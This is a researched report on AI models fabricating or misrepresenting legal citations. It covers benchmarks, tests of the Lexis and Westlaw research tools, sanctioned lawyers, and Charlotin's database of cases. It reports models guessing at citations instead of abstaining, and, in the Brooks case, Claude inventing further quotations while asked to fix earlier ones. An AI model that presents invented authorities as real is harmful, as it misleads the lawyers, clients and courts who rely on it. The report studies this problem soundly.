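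The higher scores for checking citations are also inflated. When a model had to find an error in a citation, it earned two points out of five for claiming an error and failing to correct it, even if the citation was right. A model that claimed an error in every citation and corrected none would therefore score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. Scores were higher when the models had to decide whether a cited case was the right one, but in the example that Chen and colleagues print, the correct case appears in the first sentence of the question. Checking may still be easier than recall, but the gap is smaller than the scores suggest.

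A side experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative about invention. They told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. Llama 3.1 8B, which had never abstained before, then abstained 37% of the time. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 10% to 30%, while Mistral 7B's hardly changed, reaching 1.7%. A careful prompt can therefore reduce guessing in some models, but it didn't make any of the three more accurate.

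### Wrong law and non-existent law in Colombia

The most recent of these studies, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes invented law from misused law. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. None of the models had internet access. Colombia has a civil-law system, in which lawyers argue mainly from codes and statutes, so they typically cite a numbered article.

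For 350 of the questions, a language model checked every numbered provision or ruling that the tested models cited. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to law that does not exist.

Even if models rarely fabricate citations to Colombian law, that probably shouldn't reassure lawyers. A US case citation contains a name and a number, and if a model guesses the number, it will nearly always fail to match the name. A citation to a code has only a number, so a guess will usually match a real provision about something else. For example, one of the questions concerns Article 1324 of the Commercial Code, and almost any number from 1 to 1,324 is also an article of that code. The judge will record such a guess as a wrong citation rather than an invented one. The same guessing that produces fabricated citations to US cases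 may therefore produce misrepresented citations to Colombian law.

The hardest questions support this reading. Seven of the ten worst-answered free-text questions asked for one exact fact, such as which judge wrote a particular ruling or which article of a recent statute governs a given matter. These are arbitrary details, like page numbers, and several of the rulings may be too recent to appear in the training data.

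GPT-5.4 graded the answers in this study, but it was also one of the models tested and had the best citation record. Manrique and colleagues therefore had a legal expert and two students check a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with GPT-5.4 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. Every disagreement was over an error that GPT-5.4 had missed, which suggests that the true error rate is somewhat higher. GPT-5.4 graded the overall quality of its own answers more harshly than those of the average model. But the sample contained only about 21 answers per model, too few to confirm GPT-5.4's exact citation score.

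### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from who picks the cases. A model drafting a brief can cite decisions it knows well, as GPT-3.5 tended to do with landmark cases. In the tests by Dahl and Chen and their colleagues, the researchers chose the cases, many of which were obscure. That alone would reconcile a fabrication rate of a few per cent in drafting with a failure rate above 50% on direct questions.

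The definition of an error matters about as much. The error rate on the Colombian data is 46.8% if citing real law that does not support the claim counts as an error, and 1.6% if it does not. Liu and colleagues use the narrower definition, so their 6.57% figure for GPT-5.1 is a minimum for the share of its citations that would cause problems for a lawyer.

LegalCiteBench and the Colombian benchmark ruled out web search to test what the models had memorised. Liu and colleagues do not mention whether the models they tested could search the web. GPT-5.1's 6.57% is more worrying if it could, but if it could not, the figure may overstate the risk for someone who uses ChatGPT with search switched on.

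None of these four studies measured how often a model released in 2026 fabricates citations when it can search while drafting. That is the most important missing number for anyone deciding whether to use a current chatbot for a brief. Search should help with page numbers and other arbitrary facts, because the model can copy them from a source instead of guessing. But commercial research tools linked to case databases still make citation errors.

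### What the developers have in common

Models from many companies make these errors. The 15 models in the Colombian study came from 12 developers, and even the best model got almost one citation in ten wrong. On LegalCiteBench, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others all did badly.

There is less evidence of fabrication in the narrow sense. The eight models in the drafting experiment all came from OpenAI. In the Colombian study, Amazon's Nova Lite and NVIDIA's Nemotron had the highest rates of citing non-existent law, at 5.8% and 4.9%. If all 15 models gave about the same number of citations, these two produced fewer than half of the roughly 80 invented ones, so other developers' models must have invented some too.

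The models also tend to make the same mistakes. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As a result, a majority vote of all 15 models was less accurate (84%) than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (90.5%). Free-text citations leave far more room for different errors, so two models may well invent different cases. Still, a second chatbot's answer on a point of law is not an independent opinion.

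The developers' models fabricate citations at different rates. Among OpenAI's models, the rate varied twentyfold over two years and did not fall steadily. Among the models in the Colombian test, the share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron. Two firms that both "used AI" may therefore have run very different risks, depending on which product they used and when.

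This fits a common cause that varies in strength. Models from different developers tend to guess at citations, as one would expect if the tendency comes from training and testing methods the developers share. Even a model with a low fabrication rate could produce hundreds of cases at unrelated firms. At GPT-4o's 1.23%, the lowest rate in the drafting experiment, a thousand drafts with 20 citations each would contain about 250 fakes, whether spread across many drafts or concentrated in a few.

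## Why research tools linked to case databases still get citations wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results, so the model has sources to copy from. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research, and both sell RAG tools that search their own databases.

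Such tools should seldom invent a case. They still misdescribe real ones, and following a question through the software shows why.

### From the question to the link

The software typically converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for documents with similar embeddings. This can retrieve the wrong documents when the question doesn't name the legal issue. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a Thomson Reuters tool whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. They also asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned a real but obscure opinion by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's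 name was William Luther.

The software then ranks the documents and keeps the best matches. Similar wording is no guarantee that a decision is still good law, or that it applies in the right state. In an answer about car searches, Lexis+ AI relied on a California decision called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* is the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

Next, the model receives text from the documents. Judges spend much of an opinion setting out the parties' arguments, the lower court's reasoning and laws they are about to strike down, rather than their own view. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land, without mentioning that the court had struck down the law in that case. Outsiders can see which documents the tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they can't tell whether it received the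 crucial lines and failed to use them.

Even when the tool retrieves the right passage, the model may write something the passage doesn't support. It is still predicting tokens, and what it learned in training can outweigh the retrieved text. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. It also described a nonexistent paragraph of a bankruptcy rule.

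The last step is to attach citations and links. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers would have no link to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

Links in case databases can also be wrong. When Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, both Westlaw and Lexis imported its text and added links from it to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The companies removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision that has the same citation.

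So a search that goes wrong mostly produces misrepresented citations, not invented ones.

### When no case fits

A search can return its closest matches even when none of them answers the question, and the model then has to recognise that none does. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this step separately, using passages in which a court cites a case and describes its holding. He removed the description and gave models five possible holdings and the option "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none".

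Six text-generating models chose a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. When the correct holding was present, they wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time. One model designed to output probabilities instead of text chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages that had no correct one, but it also rejected all the holdings in 26% of the passages that did. Developers can therefore reduce wrong citations only by having the tool give no citation more often, which customers may not welcome.

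The experiment used fairly cheap models on low reasoning settings and without search, so its percentages are not error rates for Westlaw or Lexis.

### The 17% to 33% figure

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without search. They had registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

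The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but lacked a supporting citation. An additional grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

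Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for the lower figure and six or seven for the higher one. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower than Westlaw's largely because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, close to half of the responses from each of these two Thomson Reuters tools were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but when the Thomson Reuters tools did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

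These figures are shares of whole answers and count every false statement about the law, unlike GPT-5.1's 6.57% fabrication rate. None of the 20 hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues print as examples involves an invented case. But they mention a law professor's report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 when that year was still in the future, so invented cases had not disappeared.

The researchers estimated what had contributed to the errors by comparing the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it gave. An error could have more than one cause.

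| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These shares are based on a few dozen errors per tool, but the contrast between Lexis and Westlaw is large. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant material and then misread it.

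### What the companies meant by "hallucination-free"

The companies and the researchers disagree partly about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for made-up cases, statutes and regulations. When LexisNexis launched a new version of its tool in 2024, it said it was promising "not perfection", only that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. That may well be true if it means that every link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a real citation makes a claim reliable only if the authority supports that claim for the relevant court and date.

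The researchers have the stronger argument, because a lawyer cites a case for what it decided. But the distinction is useful, because a tool that never invented a case would have prevented the six fake decisions in *Mata*.

A stronger objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate how often lawyers get bad answers in ordinary use, and say that only the companies know what lawyers typically ask. The figures therefore don't support the common claim that legal research tools are wrong between 17% and 33% of the time. But the researchers wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, as the advertising claimed, and their results show that it had not. Errors were also common on conventional bar exam questions.

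Another possible complaint is that Ask Practical Law AI is a poor choice for general research because it searches only articles about legal practice, not case law. The first release of the study covered no other Thomson Reuters tool because the company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters granted access after the results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

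### A newer test, on statutes

The products have changed since 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. More recently, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the Westlaw and Lexis+ AI survey features, which compare the law across all fifty states, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%.

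Westlaw's feature gave too many false positives, and Lexis's missed 71% of the laws it should have found. When asked which states may deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's feature wrongly included 20 states, in some cases because it had misread statutes on deducting child support. A lawyer who relied on those answers would be citing real statutes for something they don't provide.

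The scores are probably somewhat too low. The answer key came from a US Department of Labor survey that had missed many laws, and the researchers corrected it fully only when scoring STARA, a research tool some of them had helped develop. The correction raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's would probably rise much less, because only 5 of the 47 apparent false alarms they checked turned out to be correct. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background information. The test covered statutes, so it gives no error rate for case citations.

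Anecdotal evidence comes from a public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), who said that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

### Lawyers who named a professional tool

The best-documented court case is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal against a drug trafficking sentence. The judges grew suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They looked up three suspect citations and found that the authorities were real but did not contain the quoted words. The brief also misdescribed two decisions. For example, it claimed that the court had reversed a sentence enhancement in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

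The rest of the account comes from the lawyer, Steven Howe, who told the court that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that he had not adequately checked it and that AI had generated the false quotations. The opinion mentions no CoCounsel logs and no response from Thomson Reuters. Howe had a reason to blame software, since making up the quotations himself would have been worse, but the file name supports his account.

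The court removed him from the case, denied him payment and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. Casetext, which made the original CoCounsel, had claimed in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts". False quotations should be the easiest error for such a company to prevent, since it has the full text of the opinions and could search them for the quoted words.

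The cause is less clear in other cases. In a fraud suit in Washington, D.C., all nine citations in one brief were wrong. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* quotes a lawyer who had reviewed the brief as saying that her colleague blamed Grammarly and Lexis's cite-checking tool. The National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) adds a third product, ProWritingAid. Because this explanation is secondhand and involves three products, it is poor evidence against any one of them. The judge found that the colleague was reckless not to verify the citations.

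In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), the Northern District of California called the record "less than clear" about where a fake citation came from. The court did not need to know, because a lawyer's duty is the same whether the supposed law comes from generative AI, Westlaw or a treatise. In a second order, *Hill v. Workday* (2026), it attributed the citation partly to AI and "ultimately" to a lack of care and supervision.

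Lawyers name general chatbots more often than legal research tools. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Only 34 identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw tools in six, Lexis tools in three and CoCounsel in one. Without knowing how many lawyers used each product, we can't turn these counts into rates. Lawyers also have a reason to name a respected product if they can, because relying on Westlaw sounds more careful than relying on a free chatbot.

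### What this means for the cause

The trouble in *Mata* could have arisen because the firm had economised on legal research. But Howe's office had paid for CoCounsel, and he still filed false quotations. Better research access probably prevents many invented cases, but it doesn't remove the language model. Westlaw's 2024 tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so a firm that switched to it from ChatGPT may have kept much the same model and added a search engine.

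The remaining errors are also harder to notice, because a hurried lawyer may stop checking once the link opens a real opinion. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Damien Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. That count is not limited to filers who used research tools linked to case databases.

A trusted brand may make lawyers less likely to check citations and courts more forgiving of errors. Charlotin lists a January 2026 case, *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, another research service, and refused to impose sanctions. But Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, which had no reputation in law, and Howe told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, not that he had trusted the Westlaw name.

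## How a fabricated citation gets past the lawyer who signs

A fabricated citation in a lawyer's brief normally passes several people before it reaches a judge, whichever tool produced it. Someone researches the law, someone writes a draft, a senior lawyer reviews it, someone checks the citations, and the responsible lawyer signs and files the brief. If that lawyer is not admitted in the court, a local lawyer signs too. Since 2025, judges have described enough of these failures in detail for readers to follow them stage by stage, but much of the detail comes from lawyers explaining themselves to the judge who was about to decide their punishment.

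### Research and the first draft

A lawyer who finds a case in a database has usually read at least part of it before citing it, so the research includes much of the verification. A language model produces a finished paragraph with citations before anyone has opened a case, and verification becomes a separate task that somebody has to decide to do.

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, filed a brief for a defendant in a New York trademark suit, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla tried to reconstruct his method from his letters, emails and sworn testimony. He had given up his Casetext subscription because of the cost, and searched with Google, Google Scholar and vLex, a cheaper research service with AI features. When he found only a reference to an unpublished decision, he looked for other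 cases that cited it. Failla did not object to that as part of research, but it told him only what other judges thought the decision said, so he still had to read the decision itself.

Feldman suggested that automated citation checkers had introduced the fakes. Failla did not believe him and concluded that he had used AI to generate them.

Some lawyers don't know where their citations came from. One told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that she "assumed" hers were from Westlaw, because she did all her research there. She had not checked her Westlaw search history before filing, and later agreed that Westlaw had not produced the citations.

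In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), a dispute over a lawyer's fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides unusually cited fake cases, six in all, which neither side's lawyer had opened. Kathleen Wilson, for the plaintiff, drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used research software that her Texas firm had acquired about three months earlier. Williams first told Judge Sharion Aycock that the developer had built the software for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. She changed her account when Aycock asked why she had used it for a Mississippi case.

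### Review by a supervisor

A supervising lawyer should either read the cited authorities or find out who has. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer defending an online retailer in Philadelphia, did ask. She swore that she had told a new law clerk, who had recently graduated, to "double confirm" every citation, and that the clerk had assured her it was done. But the clerk had researched the brief with Lexis's AI tools, so Anderson was relying on the person who made the errors to confirm that there were none.

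Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, identified eight places where the brief misquoted a decision, cited it for something it did not support or relied on the wrong jurisdiction. On the day the opposing lawyers pointed out one false quotation, Anderson's staff caught the same clerk using AI in two other cases, but nobody at the firm connected this with the false quotation until the judge's order arrived. Anderson fired the clerk. Kearney thought she should have trained the clerk instead, and held that a signing lawyer cannot delegate the duty to a subordinate, even a trusted one.

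Additional reviewers don't necessarily catch a fabricated citation. In *Lafontant v. Coolidge-CLK St. Germane, LLC* (E.D. La. 2025), one associate drafted the brief, a second reviewed and edited it, and Pius Obioha signed it. He had read the first draft but not the final one, and had not checked the cases. The brief cited a nonexistent case to support the claim that a tenant owes no rent if the landlord fails to provide a habitable home. That claim contradicts Louisiana law, so a reviewer who knew the subject might have noticed the error without looking anything up.

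Sometimes no one is assigned to check the citations. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026), the most junior lawyer on one case was only admonished because his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check a colleague's work.

### The cite-check

A cite-check is a separate pass through the finished brief to verify every citation in it, down to the page numbers and quotations.

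By his own account, Feldman replaced this with three rounds of software. He ran some of his arguments through vLex, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. Failla concluded that the fakes were already in the draft, in which case all three rounds failed to remove them. If Feldman's own story were true, the checking had introduced them. Either way, opening the cited cases would have exposed the fakes.

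*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts Judge Jerry Edwards's order of 18 May 2026 in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana. According to the order, a lawyer named Wilkins had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, generate a brief, and a law clerk who checked the draft found invented quotations. Wilkins gave Claude the list, told it to correct them, and filed the second version without reviewing it, though it contained more invented material. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Edwards found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined Wilkins $1,000.

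The clerk's check was sound, but Claude rewrote the draft afterward, so the check did not cover the new version. Lowe's, the opposing party, had asked the judge to look at the whole firm, alleging an "unchecked habit" of misquoting, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026).

Wilkins, Anderson and Schwartz all made the same mistake: each sent the question back to whoever, or whatever, had produced the error.

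### Why a quick read is not enough

A brief filed in a federal court in Indiana in July 2025 cited *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, supposedly a May 2019 decision of the same court. The citation included a Westlaw number and a docket number ending in the initials JRS and DLP. The brief cited the case for the rule that a party seeking documents must show that they are relevant, which few lawyers would question. A magistrate judge examined the citation in a *Report and Recommendation*. The docket number exists, but it belongs to a case that involves neither Perry nor the city. JRS and DLP are the initials of two real judges of that court, Sweeney and Pryor, but neither ever had that case. The lawyer conceded that the citation does not exist.

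A reader who skims tests whether the legal point sounds right and whether the citation looks like a citation. *Perry* passes both tests. Before language models, the second test was useful because anyone who wrote down a docket number, two sets of initials and a database number had almost certainly copied them from a real document, but a model can generate all of these without one. Damien Charlotin told the AFP news agency that since no lawyer knows every past case, the only way to tell whether one exists is to check.

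A lawyer should catch some fabricated citations just by skimming them. In a later filing, Feldman wrote that his opponents' argument on a point of New York consumer law relied on *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, supposedly a federal case from Washington, D.C. Failla thought the mismatch between that court and a question of New York law should have been enough to make a lawyer pause. The two reporter references lead to a criminal appeal and a dispute over the definition of "retail pet stores". Feldman had meant a decision of New York's highest court that he had cited correctly earlier in the same suit.

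### How long checking takes

Checking time grows in proportion to the number of citations. Suppose it takes five minutes to open a case, find the cited page and read enough to confirm the point. Then 30 citations take two and a half hours. Feldman's 60 would have taken five hours, and the 87 in an average federal appeals brief, by Liu and colleagues' count, would take more than seven. Confirming only that a case exists may take one minute, while checking a long opinion on a difficult point can take much longer than five.

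Spot checks save time, but they work better when more of the citations are fake. If one of a brief's 30 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks five at random has a one in six chance of finding it. With 14 fakes among 60 citations, as in *Flycatcher*, checking five at random would find at least one fake about 75% of the time, and would take 25 minutes at five minutes each. Feldman testified that he had no time to visit the law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis for free, but lack of time explains skipping a full check much better than it explains skipping even a spot check.

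### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with help from an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

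Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

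In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), 127 upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with o1-preview (a general OpenAI model from 2024), with Vincent AI (a vLex product that searches legal sources), or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks and improved their work. But the students left some hallucinations in the work they did with o1-preview, while their work with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as their work without AI.

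The students' results can't separate automation bias from haste or lack of skill, because the researchers compared tools and did not vary how far the students trusted them. The radiologists, unlike lawyers, had to judge a difficult image with no reference to look it up in. A lawyer who doubts a citation can check in a minute whether it exists, so if automation bias plays a role here, it mostly stops lawyers from checking. That explanation fits Feldman reasonably well. Wilkins is harder to explain this way, since his clerk had just shown him that the tool had invented quotations in the same brief.

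### Local counsel and the signature

A lawyer not admitted to a court can usually get permission to appear there in a single case (admission *pro hac vice*) by working with a local lawyer who is admitted. The local lawyer is supposed to make sure the visitor follows the court's rules. Under the Mississippi court's rule, the local lawyer "remains responsible to the client and responsible for the conduct of the proceeding".

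In *Withers* neither local lawyer had done this. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton did not know that the city's papers were being filed. He had previously let Williams put his electronic signature on papers he had not read, and he accepted that she had reason to think she could do it again. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". She removed both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each. She ordered Wilson to pay $2,500 and Williams to pay $3,500, and barred both from appearing in that court for two years.

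Other courts have treated local counsel very differently. A magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Kearney did not fine Jeffrey Goldin, who had signed Anderson's brief without reading the cases. In Oregon, by contrast, a local lawyer has to pay $14,205.66 for failing to supervise a visiting colleague who cited nonexistent cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026).

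The courts have the stronger argument about duty, because a signature that certifies nothing is useless to the judge. But local counsel needs time to check a brief properly, and that takes planning. The Delaware lawyer could have done little with a brief that arrived at the last minute except refuse to sign it. Under the arrangement Goldin and Anderson have since made, local counsel receives every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of each one.

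### The version that goes to court

Somebody should check the final text before filing, because any edit can add an error. Obioha read the wrong draft, and Wilkins filed a rewrite that nobody had read. Even a lawyer who intends to review everything can miss a part. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (August 2026), a patent lawyer had edited an AI draft by jumping from section to section. He believed he had covered all of it, but he had missed a page that argued for the wrong interpretation of his client's patent. The brief contained no fake cases, he disclosed the errors himself, and Judge Choe-Groves did not sanction him.

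Filing also gives the other lawyers on the case another chance to catch a false citation, because the court's electronic system notifies them. McClinton acknowledged that he should have read the city's papers when the notice came. A lawyer who finds an error at that point can still withdraw the brief. Another defendant's lawyer alerted Feldman within two days, and Feldman asked that lawyer to check his replacement draft. He then filed two more papers with false citations. Failla entered a default judgment, so Feldman's client lost without a ruling on its defence. In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

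### What the lawyers knew

Some lawyers may not have known that AI tools invent cases. Schwartz's claim in 2023 that he did not know was plausible. Wilson told Aycock in January 2026 that she had not even known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, but found only that she knew or reasonably should have known, which leaves open what she actually knew. A month later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026), which covers Mississippi and Louisiana, held that ignorance of the risk no longer excuses anyone. Wilson's later conduct suggests that knowing of the risk would not have been enough to prevent the error. In March 2026, two months after the hearing, she filed two more documents containing AI-invented authorities in a bankruptcy court.

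Other lawyers knew the risks and did not check the citations. Edwards wrote that Wilkins "affirmatively knew the risks". Williams had attended courses that covered AI, and her own firm's policy, adopted in 2025, required its lawyers to verify the software's output. Feldman belongs in this group too, at least from his second filing on. Failla found that he either knew his cases were not good law or had consciously avoided finding out.

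A lawyer may also believe that someone else has checked the citations. Anderson relied on her clerk's assurance, and Obioha had delegated the review to a second lawyer. Local counsel tend to assume that the lead lawyer has checked. General warnings about chatbots are least likely to reach these lawyers, because they may not use chatbots themselves. Ridgeway and McClinton told Aycock that they did not use AI, and neither knew that the lawyer whose brief carried their signatures used it.

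## How cases are caught and counted, and what the counts leave out

A fabricated citation that gets past the signing lawyer is counted only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and a person who keeps a list finds what the judge wrote. Any figure for how common the problem is, or for which lawyers cause it, depends on how often those things happen.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, keeps the list of cases that nearly everyone cites. He started it because he was teaching his students about hallucinations and had no data on the size of the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

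Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough. As an exception, he includes some decisions in which AI use was "alleged but not confirmed", which he calls a judgment call. He also warns that he does not track the wider set of fake citations.

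Charlotin's earliest entries include borderline cases. In April 2023, two months before the *Mata* sanctions, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a "fable" he had written with ChatGPT, which is not a citation. In May 2023 an appeals court in Western Australia remarked that a man without a lawyer may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester the same month is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether the court issued a formal decision.

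Each entry gives the case, court, date, type of party, AI tool, outcome, any monetary penalty, and the number and kind of errors. The total is the number of court matters, not citations. *Mata*, for example, is one entry, though Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation under it.

The database often doesn't name the AI tool used. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, only four name one: ChatGPT in three and Google's AI Overview in one. Another eight list the tool as "Unidentified" and 38 as "Implied", which seems to mean that AI use was inferred from the errors themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, went through the whole file on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 117 named a tool.

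Of those 50 entries, 21 list no outcome and another 11 list only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions, although people often call it one. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 US lawyer entries.

Charlotin doesn't find all the cases himself. Thirteen of the 50 entries credit somebody else, and nine of those credit Jesse Schaefer. The Straits Times points out that a crowd-sourced list cannot be definitive. Charlotin has used the database to develop an automated citation checker, PelAIkan, which he offers to demonstrate to readers. That gives him some stake in the problem getting attention, but anyone who doubts an entry can usually look up the decision.

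### How fast the list has grown

The database had 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, when Willison wrote about it, and 712 by the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill found 2,184 there in October. Demir reported 2,203 the same month, 1,264 of them from 2026. The newest exact figure is 2,334, which Robert reported in November.

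The list grew faster and faster during 2025, but it has grown at a roughly constant pace since the start of 2026. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. The list then grew by about 5.3 cases a day from the end of December to May, and by about 5.0 from May to October.

The number of bad filings may have levelled off, or five a day may be about as many as Charlotin and his volunteers can process. "It's really starting to feel a bit too much," he said in December.

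The count for the most recent months is always too low, because some decisions are found late. By Demir's figures, 939 entries date from before 2026, but the list had only 712 entries in total at the end of December 2025. So some 227 older decisions, nearly a quarter of the 939, were added after that. A few dozen may date from December itself, but the others took longer to find.

*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of court cases worldwide involving AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. If the scholar used a list like Charlotin's, some of the third-quarter fall could be due to cases that had not yet been found. This delay is a weaker explanation for the second-quarter fall, because there had been at least three months to find those cases.

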